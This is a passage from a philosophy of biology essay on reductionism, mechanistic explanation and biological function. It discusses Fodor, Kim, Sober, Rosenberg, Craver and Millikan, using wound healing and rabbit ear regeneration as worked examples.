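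Fodor's version is about laws. Suppose it is a law of some higher-level science that whatever has property P also comes to have property Q. P has the physical forms A₁, A₂ and so on, and Q has the forms B₁, B₂ and so on. Physics has a separate law for each form: if A₁ then B₁, if A₂ then B₂. If bridge principles identify P with "A₁ or A₂ or …" and Q with "B₁ or B₂ or …", the higher-level law follows. Fodor did not dispute the logic. But he thought that such lists, like a list of all the physical forms of money, cannot be part of a law, so the derivation shows that the higher-level statement is true without showing why it is a law.

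Jaegwon Kim attacked the argument at two points. In 1989 he argued that reductionists need only local reductions. Even if pain takes different physical forms in humans and octopuses, neuroscientists might reduce human pain to one kind of state and octopus pain to another. If local reductions are enough, the third premise is false. In 1992 he used the example of jade, which turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Tests on samples of jadeite don't support conclusions about all jade, so "jade" is a poor term for a scientific law. Kim argued that if the physical forms of pain are as different as the argument requires, then "pain" is a poor term for a scientific law too. That would weaken the first premise, because it would be doubtful that pain in general explains much.

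Sober accepts neither reply as a complete answer. If psychologists have good explanations that refer to pain in general, reducing only human pain leaves those explanations unreduced. And some multiply realised properties clearly explain things. Evolutionary biologists, for example, use the concept of fitness in successful models of how altruism evolves, though fitness has a different physical basis in a bacterium than in a bird.

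He himself disputes the second premise. He argues that an explanation with more detail than the listener wants is still an explanation, unlike a false one. The peg's particles have a great deal to do with why it fits, unlike its green paint. Suppose that cigarettes contain one of two carcinogens, and that one causes cancer in 30 per cent of the people who inhale it and the other in 10 per cent. If half of smokers inhale each, the higher-level law gives every smoker a risk of 20 per cent, which is the average of the two risks and is wrong for any smoker whose brand is known. Here the molecular explanation is more accurate, and it might also help a doctor choose a treatment.

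As for Fodor's lists, Sober notes that the law "water boils above 100°C" also covers a list of cases, such as 101°C and 102°C. Someone might answer that water boils in the same way at all these temperatures, whereas the physical forms of P have little in common. Sober grants the difference but doesn't see why it should prevent a list from appearing in a law. Fodor conceded that his ban on such laws was "not strictly mandatory".

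Sober concludes that general and detailed explanations have different virtues, and that choosing between them is partly a matter of taste. This is hard to accept for Mendel's law, where someone who knows only the molecular details seems to have missed why the odds are equal. Most of the argument's defenders agree that the physical facts at any moment determine the higher-level facts at that moment, but Sober points out a consequence they usually overlook. A complete physical description, unlike a description from any higher-level science, already fixes the probability of everything that happens next, so adding biological or psychological facts to it would not change any prediction.

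### Rosenberg and the fruit fly

Rosenberg once criticized reduction in genetics. In 1985 he argued that the routes from DNA to a fly's red eyes are so numerous and tangled that no useful molecular definition of the gene for red eyes is possible. He also wrote that developmental biologists did not seem close to a molecular explanation of how organs form. In *Reductionism Redux* (1997), he writes that events have since made that judgement out of date.

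Biologists have made discoveries about how a fruit fly egg becomes a larva. Before fertilisation, cells next to the egg supply it with RNA copied from a gene called *bicoid*, and the RNA attaches at the end that will become the head. After fertilisation, the egg makes a protein from this RNA, and the protein spreads towards the tail, becoming more dilute as it goes. It switches a certain gene on at high concentrations and off at low ones. It acts on about twenty-five genes that divide the embryo into segments. Several of these genes make proteins that spread and switch on further genes, so the embryo is divided more and more finely.

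In 1995, Walter Gehring's laboratory activated a gene called *eyeless* in parts of the fly where it is normally inactive, and the flies grew eyes on their wings, legs and antennae. The light-sensitive cells in these eyes responded to light. Gehring estimated that building an eye takes about 2,500 of the fly's roughly 17,000 genes, and that *eyeless* directly or indirectly controls all 2,500. The corresponding mouse gene also made flies grow extra eyes when the researchers put it into them.

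Rosenberg based a different kind of reductionism on these results. Developmental biologists wanted to trace one complete path from the molecules in an egg to an animal, not to derive laws, of which he thought they had few. One such path would show that molecules can build an embryo without help from anything else, and biologists could trace the others later. This form of reductionism avoids the difficulties with bridge principles because it does not require a molecular definition of "eye" or "gene".

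The evidence Rosenberg cites does not fully support his claim. A mouse gene can trigger the growth of an eye on a fly's leg, but it acts more like a switch than a plan, and the fly's own cells have to build the eye. Rosenberg admits that development needs cells and that the egg's structure comes from the mother, but he expects biologists to eventually explain these in molecular terms too. Jason Robert has objected that the experiments cannot support this expectation. To find out what a gene does, researchers change it and hold the rest of the cell fixed, so they cannot learn from the results how much the rest contributes.

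Rosenberg also claims that developmental biologists never explain molecular events by higher-level ones. The growth of the aorta appears to be a counterexample, because the explanation uses blood flow to account for a change in gene activity. In the embryo, certain genes change the shape of the arteries, which changes the flow of blood. The new flow then changes which genes are active, and this makes the arch of the aorta asymmetrical.

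He would answer that flowing blood consists of molecules, and he has a general argument for this reply. Suppose a segment of an embryo stops a protein from spreading. If the segment consists of molecules, then surely the molecules stop the protein. If the segment had a power beyond that of its molecules, organisms would not be entirely physical. And if "the segment did it" is only a better explanation *for us*, that is a fact about human beings rather than embryos.

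This is a strong argument against higher-level things having extra powers. It is less effective against Kitcher, who never claimed that chromosomes do anything their molecules don't do. He argued that any process of pairing and separation produces the same odds, a fact that doesn't depend on who is asking.

### Five claims about autonomy

Biologists and philosophers who say that biology is autonomous can therefore mean quite different things. Hermida and Ladyman (2025), in *Physical Explanation and the Autonomy of Biology*, distinguish five claims, counting chemistry as part of the physical throughout. They accept three of them:

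- *Scientific status*: biology is a genuine science, as physics and chemistry are.
- *Methodological distinctness*: biology has its own concepts, methods, problems and theoretical approaches. Living things are unusually complex and variable, and they carry information from their evolutionary past. Even clones raised in the same conditions differ in personality and life span.
- *Explanatory irreducibility*: biology as a whole cannot be explanatorily reduced to physics. The usual reasons are multiple realisation, the role of evolutionary history, and biologists' explanations of parts by what they are for.

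They reject the other two:

- *Irrelevance of physical laws*: physical laws, and perhaps laws in general, have no bearing on biological explanations.
- *Primacy of biological explanation*: biological phenomena must have biological explanations.

The biologist Ernst Mayr came close to claiming that physics is irrelevant to biology when he said that disturbances among elementary particles ordinarily have no effect at higher levels of life. Hermida and Ladyman reply that physics covers far more than elementary particles. A palaeontologist who wants to know what the earliest relatives of squid ate cannot assume that they were carnivores just because all the living ones are. She needs mechanics to work out what their shells and teeth could do.

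Few writers explicitly defend the claim about primacy, but the philosopher John Dupré wrote in 1993 that "biological phenomena must be explained in terms of biological laws and principles". Hermida and Ladyman answer with two cases.

Their first case is a cataract that appears in childhood. The lens of the eye contains a protein called γD-crystallin, and some children inherit a mutation that replaces one of its building blocks, a proline at position 23. The change barely alters the protein's shape, and in solution the mutant behaves much like the normal form. But the mutant dissolves less well as the temperature rises, whereas normal γD-crystallin dissolves better. In 2007 McManus and colleagues traced the difference to how the molecules bind to one another. The attraction between mutant molecules depends strongly on which sides face each other, and their binding energy increases sharply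 with temperature. At body temperature the mutant protein comes out of solution as a solid, and the lens turns cloudy. This explains a medical condition using only binding energy, temperature and a change from liquid to solid.

The other case is the rise of water in trees. A tall tree moves water many metres up from its roots without a pump. The water forms an unbroken column inside narrow tubes of dead cells. It evaporates through small pores in the leaves because the pressure of water vapour is usually higher inside the pores than in the air outside. As it evaporates, it pulls up the water below it. The column does not snap because water molecules cling to one another and to the walls of the tubes. Each molecule has a slight negative charge at its oxygen end and a slight positive charge at its hydrogen end, so the negative end of one attracts the positive end of the next.

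These cases refute the claim that every biological phenomenon needs a biological explanation, but not the more cautious claim that physical explanations of living things are usually inadequate. Hermida and Ladyman acknowledge that Dupré may have meant something like the second claim. Both explanations also assume a good deal of biology. The account of rising water starts with a tree that already has tubes and pores, and doesn't explain how trees grow them or came to have them.

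Hermida and Ladyman can accept that biology is irreducible and still offer reductions without contradiction, because they use "reduction" in two senses. One is deriving the explanations of one theory from those of another, as Nagel wanted, and they agree that this fails for biology. The other is explaining the behavior of a whole by the behavior of its parts, which biologists do all the time.

### Parts and their interactions

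Many critics of this second kind of reduction assume that it considers each part separately. Mayr wrote in 2004 that reduction breaks its promise "by failing to consider the interaction of the components". Alexander Powell and Dupré argued in 2009 that explanations can rarely rely on the properties of isolated components alone, because the relations between components are often what matters.

The cataract shows why this objection doesn't apply to reductionism. Single molecules of the mutant protein are almost normal, but they stick together in a harmful way, and the physical explanation describes how. Similarly, no single water molecule can hold up a column of water. Hermida and Ladyman argue that reductive explanations depend on interactions in physics as much as in biology. In 2010, Dupré himself described reductionism more fairly, as the view that a lynx is nothing but physical parts "assembled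 in a certain way".

Dupré has another objection that does not depend on this mistake. He grants that reduction may show how a complex thing does what it does, but doubts that it can show which of its many abilities it will use. Hermida and Ladyman reply that the chemistry of a predator's metabolism helps to explain why it has to eat other animals. That is true, but the chemistry hardly explains why a lynx goes after one hare and ignores another. Hermida and Ladyman agree that explaining a predator's behaviour also takes ecology.

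Marie Kaiser has a better version of the complaint about isolated parts. She uses "in isolation" to mean outside the system the parts belong to, for example in a test tube. She thinks researchers learn less this way when the parts depend heavily on one another. The work on the lens protein succeeded in a test tube, where researchers could use the temperatures they needed, which were far from those of a living body. But in some networks of molecules, each component changes how the others work, and researchers cannot reconstruct what the network does from separate studies of its components.

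An emergentist such as Broad can agree that interactions matter. Broad asked whether anyone could work them out from how the parts behave in other settings. This is possible for the lens protein, because its molecules attract one another in a test tube as they do in an eye. For the tightly connected networks that worry Kaiser, a reductionist has to show that the interactions also follow from rules that hold outside the organism, not just include them in the theory.

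## How a mechanism explains the healing of a wound

A biologist usually explains how a cut closes by describing what the platelets do, what the white blood cells do next, and so on until skin covers the gap, rather than by deriving anything from laws. In the 1990s several philosophers, who became known as the *new mechanists*, began to ask what makes such a description a good explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), nearly all of them came from history and philosophy of science programmes in Chicago and Pittsburgh and worked from detailed cases in twentieth-century biology.

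### What counts as a mechanism

Philosophers' definitions of a mechanism differ a little. In 1996 Stuart Glennan defined it as a complex system that produces a behaviour because its parts interact according to causal laws. In 2000 Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver defined it as entities and activities organised so that they regularly lead from a starting condition to a final one. In 2005 William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen defined it as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation.

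Each definition excludes something that other philosophers wanted to include. Some mechanisms work only once, so they are not regular. The greenhouse effect has parts and activities that warm the Earth, but warming the Earth is not its function. Many new mechanists have therefore settled on the least demanding definition, which requires only that organised parts together produce a phenomenon. A *mechanistic explanation* shows how they produce it. Saying that skin has a healing power is not a mechanistic explanation, because it only redescribes what skin does.

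This is close to what Nicholson called a causal mechanism, except that most new mechanists think the parts and activities really are in the body.

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, objects that the minimal idea excludes too little. Her example is a nerve cell that releases chemical signals at one end when similar signals reach the other. The usual explanation is that the arriving signals open channels in the cell's membrane and charged atoms rush in, which opens further channels along the cell. Someone could instead cite a slight vibration of the membrane that always accompanies the signals but has no effect on their release, divide the cell into four large chunks, each of which changes the next, or describe every atom in the cell. These three alternatives all mention organised parts that change in regular ways and lead from the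 right input to the right output, but none is a good explanation. Franklin-Hall argues that the new mechanists have not yet found standards that exclude all three.

### Craver's test

In 2007 Craver proposed a test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism, based on experiments that biologists already do. A part belongs if it meets three conditions:

1. It is inside the whole that shows the phenomenon.
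2. Changing what the part does changes the phenomenon.
3. Changing the phenomenon changes what the part does.

The vibrating membrane fails the second condition because stopping the vibration would not affect the release of signals. The quarter of a nerve cell passes the test, since damaging it stops the release and making the cell release signals changes the state of each quarter. So the test can help separate relevant things from irrelevant ones, but it doesn't show how to divide a system into parts.

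Critics have found a deeper problem with the third condition. The closing of a wound consists of what its cells and materials do, so nobody can change the closing without changing some of them directly. This makes it hard to see how the experiment could show that the whole affects the part. Craver, Glennan and Mark Povich replied in 2021 that the test is a way of gathering evidence. On their view, something belongs to a mechanism if it lies on a causal path between the mechanism's input and its output. An experimenter who seems to act on the whole is acting on the input, for instance by making a cut, and then looking for parts that respond. She can interfere with those parts to see whether the skin still closes.

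Craver offered the three conditions as sufficient, not necessary. A part that fails them may still belong to the mechanism.

### From clot to scar

Biologists usually divide skin repair into four overlapping phases: clotting, inflammation, the growth of new tissue, and remodelling (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *Cellular and Molecular Mechanisms of Wound Repair*).

Clotting begins at once and can last several hours. The knife damages the lining of the blood vessels, which releases substances that make the vessels contract. It also exposes collagen, a tough protein that lies outside the cells. Platelets, which are small cell fragments in the blood, stick to the collagen and to one another and plug the break. Meanwhile, a series of reactions turns fibrinogen, a protein dissolved in the blood, into strands of fibrin, which form the clot. According to *Application of stem cell-derived exosomes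 in skin wound healing*, the clot also serves as a temporary scaffold for the cells that arrive next and stores growth factors, the signalling molecules that platelets release.

Inflammation starts within minutes, peaks after two or three days and can last one or two weeks, according to *Compounds of Marine Origin with Possible Applications as Healing Agents*. White blood cells called neutrophils move into the wound, where they kill bacteria and swallow debris. Other white cells, called monocytes, enter from the blood and turn into macrophages, which clear more damaged material and release signals, including TGF-β1. These signals stimulate the movement of the cells that will build new tissue, according to *Wound Healing and the Use of Medicinal Plants*.

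New tissue starts to form about three days after the injury and continues to form for weeks. Endothelial cells form new blood vessels, fibroblasts fill the gap with soft tissue, and keratinocytes, the main cells of the outer skin, cover the surface.

Remodelling begins after two or three weeks and can last a year or longer. The number of cells falls, the new blood vessels rearrange themselves, and type I collagen gradually replaces the weaker type III. *Wound healing* notes that the outer layer of human skin can regenerate completely, but the layer beneath it heals with a scar.

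These periods depend on the wound. *Transcriptomic analysis of human skin wound healing and rejuvenation* tracked gene activity for four weeks after small laser wounds. Most processes in the outer layer of the skin were back to normal by day 7 and most inflammatory ones by day 14, while collagen fibres began to form and mature much later.

Much of this is straightforward mechanistic explanation, since the products of one phase help to start the next. It is less clear which cells in a wound are parts of the mechanism that closes it. *Therapeutic Potential of Stem Cell-Derived Exosomes in Skin Wound Healing* reports that CD4 and CD8 white blood cells gather in wounds in large numbers, with peaks between the fifth and tenth days. It also reports that wounds close as well as usual in mice that lack one type or the other, although other inflammatory cells arrive at different times and in different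 numbers. Each type therefore meets Craver's second condition if the phenomenon is the course of the inflammation, but not if it is the closing of the wound.

If a wound still heals after certain cells are removed, those cells may normally contribute to healing, because other cells may do their work when they are missing. Bich and Bechtel (2021), in *Mechanism, autonomy and biological explanation*, note that organisms often have backups, such as extra copies of a gene, so one part can fail without any visible effect.

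### Holes in the ears of rabbits and mice

A rabbit can close a hole in its outer ear in about a month and regrow the cartilage, blood vessels and nerves within about three months, with hardly any scarring. In common laboratory mice, such a hole remains for life. Lin and colleagues investigated the cause of this difference in a 2025 study in *Science*. BGI (2025), a Chinese genomics organisation whose researchers took part, and the news article *Study Discovers a Mammalian Mechanism of Tissue Regeneration* describe the experiments.

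The team punched holes in the ears of rabbits, goats, African spiny mice, laboratory mice and rats. The rabbits, goats and spiny mice regrew the missing tissue, but in the laboratory mice and rats only the edges of the wound healed. An earlier study, *Comparative analysis of ear-hole closure identifies epimorphic regeneration as a discrete trait*, found that all 26 females and 13 of 14 males of one spiny mouse species had completely closed 4-millimetre holes by day 85.

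The early stages of regeneration were similar in rabbits and laboratory mice. Both formed a *blastema*, a mound of dividing cells that have become less specialised. In the mice, this growth was weaker and soon stopped. So the researchers now had to explain why mice started to regenerate but could not continue.

The researchers compared gene activity in individual cells and mapped it across the tissue. The largest differences were in wound-induced fibroblasts, which appear in both species only after an injury. This comparison gave them nine candidate genes. They used a virus to increase the activity of some of the leading candidates in mice and found that one gene, *Aldh1a2*, was enough to make the ear regrow. After an injury, this gene was very active in rabbits, goats and spiny mice but barely active in laboratory mice and rats.

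The gene *Aldh1a2* codes for an enzyme that helps turn vitamin A into retinoic acid, which guides how cells grow and specialise in embryos. The enzyme sets the pace of this conversion. Wei Wang, who led the research, says in *Changing one gene can restore some tissue regeneration to mice* that mice also had very active pathways for breaking down retinoic acid, which is a second disadvantage.

If a shortage of retinoic acid was the problem, supplying it should help. Injections of it closed 2-millimetre holes in mice and rats within 30 days, and cartilage and sensory nerves grew back. The injections worked best while the blastema was forming. Retinol, the form of vitamin A from which cells make retinoic acid, did not have this effect, which is consistent with the mice lacking the enzyme rather than the raw material. Blocking the production of retinoic acid in rabbits impaired their ability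 to regenerate.

They then asked why the gene's activity stays low in injured mice. Rabbits have six active *enhancers* for it (stretches of DNA that increase a gene's activity), two of which become active only after an injury. Mice and rats still have the corresponding DNA, but mutations have disabled it. When the team inserted a single rabbit enhancer into the DNA of mice, their own *Aldh1a2* became more active and the holes shrank.

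Broad had complained that nobody could move an entelechy from one body to another and watch what happened. Lin and colleagues did something like this with an enhancer, an ordinary piece of DNA, and found that it had a similar effect in two species. But because they moved it from one living animal to another, their result does not show that anyone could predict the effect from chemistry alone. It therefore does not fully answer Broad's question about deduction.

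The production of retinoic acid easily passes Craver's test. It takes place in cells inside the wounded ear. Increasing it in mice promotes regrowth, and reducing it in rabbits impairs regrowth. In the other direction, punching a hole in a rabbit's ear makes *Aldh1a2* more active. The punch clearly acts on the input, as Craver, Glennan and Povich describe, and not on regeneration as something separate from the cells.

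Retinoic acid passes the test but is not a master switch for healing, although BGI writes of restoring tissue by "flipping a single molecular switch". Rockefeller University's *Vitamin A may play a central role in stem cell biology* reports that, in experiments on mouse skin, Elaine Fuchs and her colleagues found that levels of retinoic acid have to fall before stem cells from hair follicles can help repair a wound. *Aldh1a2* is also not the only way to improve the healing of a mouse's ear. *Regenerative Drug Discovery Using Ear Pinna Punch Wound Model in Mice* reports that zebularine and valproic acid, two drugs that affect how cells regulate their genes, also promoted the closing of ear holes.

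The explanation also has gaps. Darden calls an incomplete account a *mechanism sketch*, in which words such as "activate" take the place of steps that nobody has yet specified. Retinoic acid "directs" fibroblasts to form new tissue, but this does not explain how the cartilage forms in the right place and shape, which a full reduction of healing would have to do.

### Who chooses the phenomenon

The new mechanists agree that a mechanism is always a mechanism *for* something, but Bich and Bechtel think the mechanists have said too little about how scientists decide what that something is. A heart regularly pumps blood and makes sounds. Biologists look for the mechanism of circulation because they think circulation is important in the life of the organism, but this reason is not part of the definition of a mechanism.

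The choice of phenomenon affects what researchers find. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman argued in 1970 that people who want to explain different things about the same system will divide it into different parts. In the study of ears, the phenomenon was the regrowth of missing tissue, so the laboratory mice failed by that standard. Someone interested only in whether the edges of a wound heal would say that the mice succeeded, and might then pay more attention to the cells that form the scar than to those that might have rebuilt the cartilage.

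Some philosophers treat a disease as a phenomenon with its own mechanism, and others treat it as the result of a healthy mechanism that has broken down. A thick scar, for example, could be the product of a scarring mechanism or of a failed repair mechanism. Bich and Bechtel accept that both approaches have been useful in medical research, but point out that neither determines which conditions are diseases. That depends partly on what the parts of a body are for, and therefore on whether healing counts as a success.

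Most new mechanists accept that human interests play some part here but deny that this makes mechanisms less real. Researchers can choose to study regrowth or scarring, but their choice has no bearing on whether retinoic acid affects either. They can also discover that they have described the phenomenon badly, as they did when the mice turned out to be able to start regenerating after all. A reductionist can accept all this, since the need to choose a question does not show that the answer involves anything besides parts and their interactions. However, researchers could not work out which question to ask just from a list of the parts and interactions in an ear.

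### Where a mechanism ends

Craver hoped that agreeing on the phenomenon would also settle which parts belong to the mechanism. Bich and Bechtel doubt it, and their main example is the circadian clock, which keeps a roughly daily rhythm in organisms from fungi to rodents. By the end of the 1990s, researchers had identified about ten proteins as the parts of the clock in each kind of organism they studied. Later techniques let them test very large numbers of genes, and Bich and Bechtel credit Zhang and Kay (2010) with identifying over a thousand that affect the length or strength of the rhythm. Since length and strength are central to what the clock does, the proteins from all these genes might count as its parts.

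Yet biologists still do not describe the clock as a mechanism with a thousand parts. Bechtel concludes that they draw its boundary according to what they want to find out. Marie Kaiser objects that a mechanism would then be little more than a feature of scientists' explanations. Glennan is more optimistic that objective boundaries exist once someone has chosen the phenomenon. He relies on Herbert Simon's idea that a system's components interact more strongly with one another than with things outside it. This difference would give researchers a reason to stop at a boundary, though in a living cell it may be gradual.

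Craver's test might also shorten the list. It isn't enough to show that a gene affects the rhythm, because the test also requires the gene's activity to change when the rhythm changes. A gene that cells need for almost everything they do could affect the clock without responding to it. But the test's conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so a gene that fails one of them could still be part of the mechanism.

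The boundary of the mechanism that heals a wound is also unclear. *Wound healing* (Wilkinson and Hardman, 2020) describes how diabetes and ageing can impair repair and lead to wounds that do not close. What goes wrong in diabetes therefore affects how a cut finger heals, but it would be odd to count the pancreas as part of the mechanism that closes the cut. If a small cut has no effect on the pancreas, Craver's test gives no reason to include the pancreas. The finger still depends on it, as it does on the heart and lungs. This dependence was part of Nicholson's objection to treating the steps of healing as self-contained. Bich and Bechtel respond to such problems by studying how the whole organism controls its mechanisms, but they do not think biologists should stop looking for mechanisms.

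### Whether mechanistic explanations are reductions

Most new mechanists say that explaining how a wound heals in terms of its cells and molecules is not reduction, though it looks like it. They have two main reasons. First, Nagel's model of reduction requires deriving laws, and they do not derive any. Second, their explanations usually include several levels at once. The account of the rabbit's ear includes a hole, a blastema, fibroblasts, a gene and an enhancer, and does not treat the enhancer as the real explanation and the rest as a summary of it.

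Some of this disagreement is about the word "reduction". The account of clotting is an explanatory reduction, whether or not it uses laws. Mechanists often add that a mechanism is more than the sum of its parts, meaning that the arrangement of the parts matters. Rearranging the grains in a heap of sand doesn't change its weight, but a clot with its fibrin in the wrong place would not stop the bleeding. A reductionist can accept this, because it is not emergence in Broad's sense.

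Rosenberg raises a more substantial problem, arguing that the new mechanists are committed to more reduction than they admit. If scientists can explain a regularity only by finding the parts that produce it, they should have to explain the regular behaviour of those parts in the same way, and then that of *their* parts. A lower-level explanation may also show that the higher-level one was wrong about the cause. For example, people native to places near the equator tend to have darker skin, but distance from the equator does not cause this. Natural selection has adjusted skin colour to ultraviolet light, which affects the body's supply of vitamin D and folate. This also explains why the Inuit, who get plenty of vitamin D from their traditional diet, are darker than their distance from the equator would suggest. Once biologists know this, distance from the equator explains nothing further.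 Rosenberg suspects that much of higher-level biology, including many generalisations about species, has the same problem.

In 2007, Craver and Bechtel tried to defend higher-level causes by arguing that they are real but that lower-level mechanisms fully explain them. Rosenberg replies, much as he did about the segments of a fly embryo, that this leaves higher-level causes with no causal role.

Mechanists answer that an explanation needs only some of the mechanism's details. Craver and David Kaplan, who defended the requirement that Rosenberg criticises, deny that adding detail always improves an explanation. Only details that make a difference to the phenomenon are relevant, and researchers can stop when more detail would no longer help them. Glennan adds that higher-level things really make a difference to what happens, though they do so because of lower-level mechanisms.

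The study of ears gives some support to both sides. "Rabbits regrow their ears and mice do not" is much like the rule about the equator. Being a rabbit does not explain the regrowth, since spiny mice regrow their ears too, as do laboratory mice injected with retinoic acid. Rosenberg is right that finding the mechanism replaced a poor explanation with a better one. But an explanation at a still lower level would not necessarily be better. A virus carrying *Aldh1a2*, an injection and a rabbit enhancer are chemically very different, but they all increase the amount of retinoic acid in the wound. An account of every atom could easily obscure this shared effect, as in Putnam's example of the peg and the board, although here the most useful level is itself partly molecular.

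Mechanists still have to explain in general how to choose the right level of explanation. Some recommend the level just below the phenomenon, but Franklin-Hall doubts that they have a principle to support this. For the ear, following that recommendation would mean stopping at the cells of the blastema. Lin and colleagues had to go to a lower level because the same kind of fibroblast was present both in the ears that regrew and in those that did not.

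## Function and the difference between repair and mere change

The researchers who punched holes in the ears of rabbits and mice took it for granted that regrowing the missing tissue was a success. They had no need to defend this, since an ear is plainly better off whole. But a list of cells and molecules doesn't seem to include the fact that one outcome is a success and another a failure. This suggests an argument against mechanism:

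1. To heal is to restore a part's ability to do what it is supposed to do.
2. A physical description covers what happens, not what is supposed to happen.
3. So even a complete physical description of a cut finger leaves out the fact that the finger heals.

A part's *function* is what it is supposed to do, as opposed to everything else it happens to do. The heart's function is to pump blood. It also makes thumping sounds, but a silent heart that pumped well would have nothing wrong with it.

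Healing seems hard to define without mentioning functions, so the first premise looks roughly right. A return to an earlier state isn't enough, since no doctor would call it healing when a tumour grows back after an operation. Nor is it necessary, since people say a scarred finger has healed even though it never quite returns to its earlier state. Defining healing as a return to working order still relies on functions because, as Robert Cummins points out in *Functional Analysis* (1975), to be in working order is just to be able to perform one's functions.

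The second premise is less secure. A physical description does not contain the words "supposed to", but it might still determine what is supposed to happen, as the dots in Lewis's picture determine its symmetry. The argument needs the stronger claim that the physical facts do not determine this, and whether that is true depends on what functions are.

### Functions as selected effects

Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, not because they thump. *Functions* (Godfrey-Smith, 1993) describes much of the work of the next twenty years as a refinement of this idea.

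It needed refining because of the word "because". A heart has to exist before it can pump, so its own pumping cannot have brought it into existence. The *selected-effects account* avoids this problem by appealing to the pumping of earlier hearts. In *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), Karen Neander identifies a part's function with the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, quotes her full definition, which comes to this. A part has the function of doing F if:

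- parts of the same type did F in the organism's ancestors;
- by doing F, they contributed to the ancestors' inclusive fitness (roughly, their success in passing on their genes, including through relatives); and
- this contribution caused natural selection to favour the genes for the part.

Pumping meets all three conditions, while thumping meets only the first, because the ancestors' hearts thumped without the thumping helping them to survive or breed. Natural selection still spread thumping hearts, because the two effects always occurred together. Buller gives the similar example of polar bears' coats, which are both warm and heavy. Only the warmth helped the bears' ancestors, so the coat's function is to keep the bear warm, not to weigh it down.

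Doctors can use heart sounds to diagnose disease, which may help some patients survive. On Neander's account, helping with diagnosis still isn't a function of the heart, because it isn't why human beings have hearts that thump.

The account also explains how a part can malfunction. A heart too diseased to pump is still supposed to pump, because pumping is why earlier hearts were passed on. Its present condition affects only its ability to pump.

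Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) gives a broader definition that also covers tools, words and customs. Under it, a thing can get the function of doing F in two ways. It may be a copy of earlier things that did F, and exist partly because they did F. Or it may be the product of something else that has the function of doing F and normally does F by making things of this kind. The second way matters for wounds because a scar is not a copy of an earlier scar.

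Philosophers who accept the general approach disagree about how much selection it requires. Buller distinguishes a strong version, in which a part must have done better than some alternative, from a weak one, in which it need only be hereditary and have helped the organism's ancestors reproduce. He prefers the weak version. Some step in making sperm or eggs might be essential and yet never have had an alternative, and it would be odd to deny it a function for that reason.

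Both versions require that the part helped the organism and not just itself. A gene in fruit flies shows why. In males with one copy, it disables the sperm that carry the other form of the gene, so 95 to 99 per cent of the working sperm carry the disabling form. Males with two copies are sterile or die before they can breed. Disabling the other sperm explains why the gene survives, but biologists don't call it a function.

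### Functions as causal roles

Cummins thought it was a mistake to use a part's function to explain why the part is there. Some single-celled organisms have a contractile vacuole, a small sac that expels excess water and keeps them from bursting in fresh water. Some of their marine relatives have the same sac, though their problem is losing water, and Cummins thought the sac was almost certainly there for the same reason in both. He argued that an organism has the sac because its genes specify one, whatever the sac does, and that natural selection can remove some genetic plans and leave others but cannot alter a plan.

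A defender of the selected-effects account can accept all this and still say that the pumping of past hearts helps explain why animals have hearts today. An animal inherits its genetic plan from ancestors that survived to breed partly because their hearts pumped.

In Cummins's own view, functions explain what a system can do. An assembly line can build a car because each worker can do one simpler task and someone has arranged the tasks in the right order. A worker's function on the line is whichever of her abilities figures in that explanation. His definition, the *causal-role account*, applies this to any system. A part has the function of doing F in a system, relative to an analysis of something the system can do, if:

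- the part is able to do F in the system; and
- the analysis appropriately and adequately explains what the system can do, partly by citing the part's ability to do F.

The heart therefore functions as a pump relative to an analysis of how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and waste. Its sounds are harder to exclude, because the circulatory system can also produce a throbbing noise, which the heart's thumping explains. Cummins replied that this analysis is hardly worth giving. An analysis is interesting to the extent that it explains a sophisticated ability by simpler abilities of a different kind, in a complex arrangement. Explaining a throb by a thump does none of this, so it is "strained and pointless" to speak of functions here. He admitted that the difference is one of degree, and that if the sound of the heart turned out to have some psychological effect, it would be perfectly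 natural to say the heart functions as a noise-maker.

Malfunction is a harder problem for Cummins's definition, which says a part must be *able* to do F in order to have the function of doing it. A heart that cannot pump then lacks the function of pumping, so it isn't failing at anything. Millikan argues that this gets purposes wrong, because a can opener that can't open cans is still a can opener, though a bad one.

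A causal-role theorist could say that a diseased heart is supposed to pump because most hearts can. Millikan doubts that averages set the right standard. Most mating displays may fail to attract a mate, but attracting one is still their function. If someone threw every mouse but one into outer space, the average conditions for mice would be those of outer space, but we could not infer from them how the last mouse ought to behave.

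Anatomists could classify a diseased organ as a heart by its position and its descent from other hearts, without deciding what hearts are for. That would explain why the organ is grouped with healthy hearts, but not why it should do what they do. In *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function*, Garson argues that the causal-role account can explain dysfunction only by appealing to history.

But the two accounts are partly compatible. Buller points out that a biologist must know how a part contributed to survival or reproduction before saying which of its effects natural selection favoured, and that this requires an analysis like Cummins's. Millikan has called Cummins's sense of function "different but equally legitimate", and denies only that it captures purpose. In her example, clouds function as rain-makers in the water cycle, but nobody thinks they are *for* making rain.

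### Two kinds of scar

A scar closes a cut fairly quickly, but it is weaker than the skin it replaces and usually has no hair or sweat glands, so it is unclear whether a scarred finger has healed.

If fast closure saved our ancestors from infection and blood loss, and the genes for scarring spread for this reason, then by Millikan's definition the body's response to wounds has the function of closing them. Each scar gets the same function because the response closes wounds by making scars. A scar that seals the cut is therefore doing what it is supposed to do. Its inability to sweat is not a malfunction, because it is not a copy of a sweat gland. But the finger's original skin was supposed to sweat, and the finger has lost that function where the scar replaced it. So healing can restore one function and not another, and the first premise of the argument should allow for this.

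Biologists would also need to know a good deal about the past. The mutations that keep laboratory mice from regrowing their ears may have spread because mice that closed their wounds faster did better, or simply by chance. The ears would look the same either way, but in the first case the lack of regrowth might be part of how a mouse's healing is supposed to work, while in the second it would just be a loss.

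The causal-role account requires no knowledge of this history. A scar functions as a barrier relative to an analysis of how the body keeps bacteria out, and it has no role in an analysis of how the body cools itself. The account doesn't determine, however, which of these abilities a healed finger ought to have. The finger's abilities before the cut can serve as the standard, but surgeons also repair hearts that have had a hole since birth and so have never worked properly.

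Other scars keep growing after the wound has closed, sometimes well beyond its edges, and may itch or hurt. The selected-effects account can treat this as a malfunction if our ancestors benefited when growth stopped in time, because whatever normally stops it has failed to perform its function.

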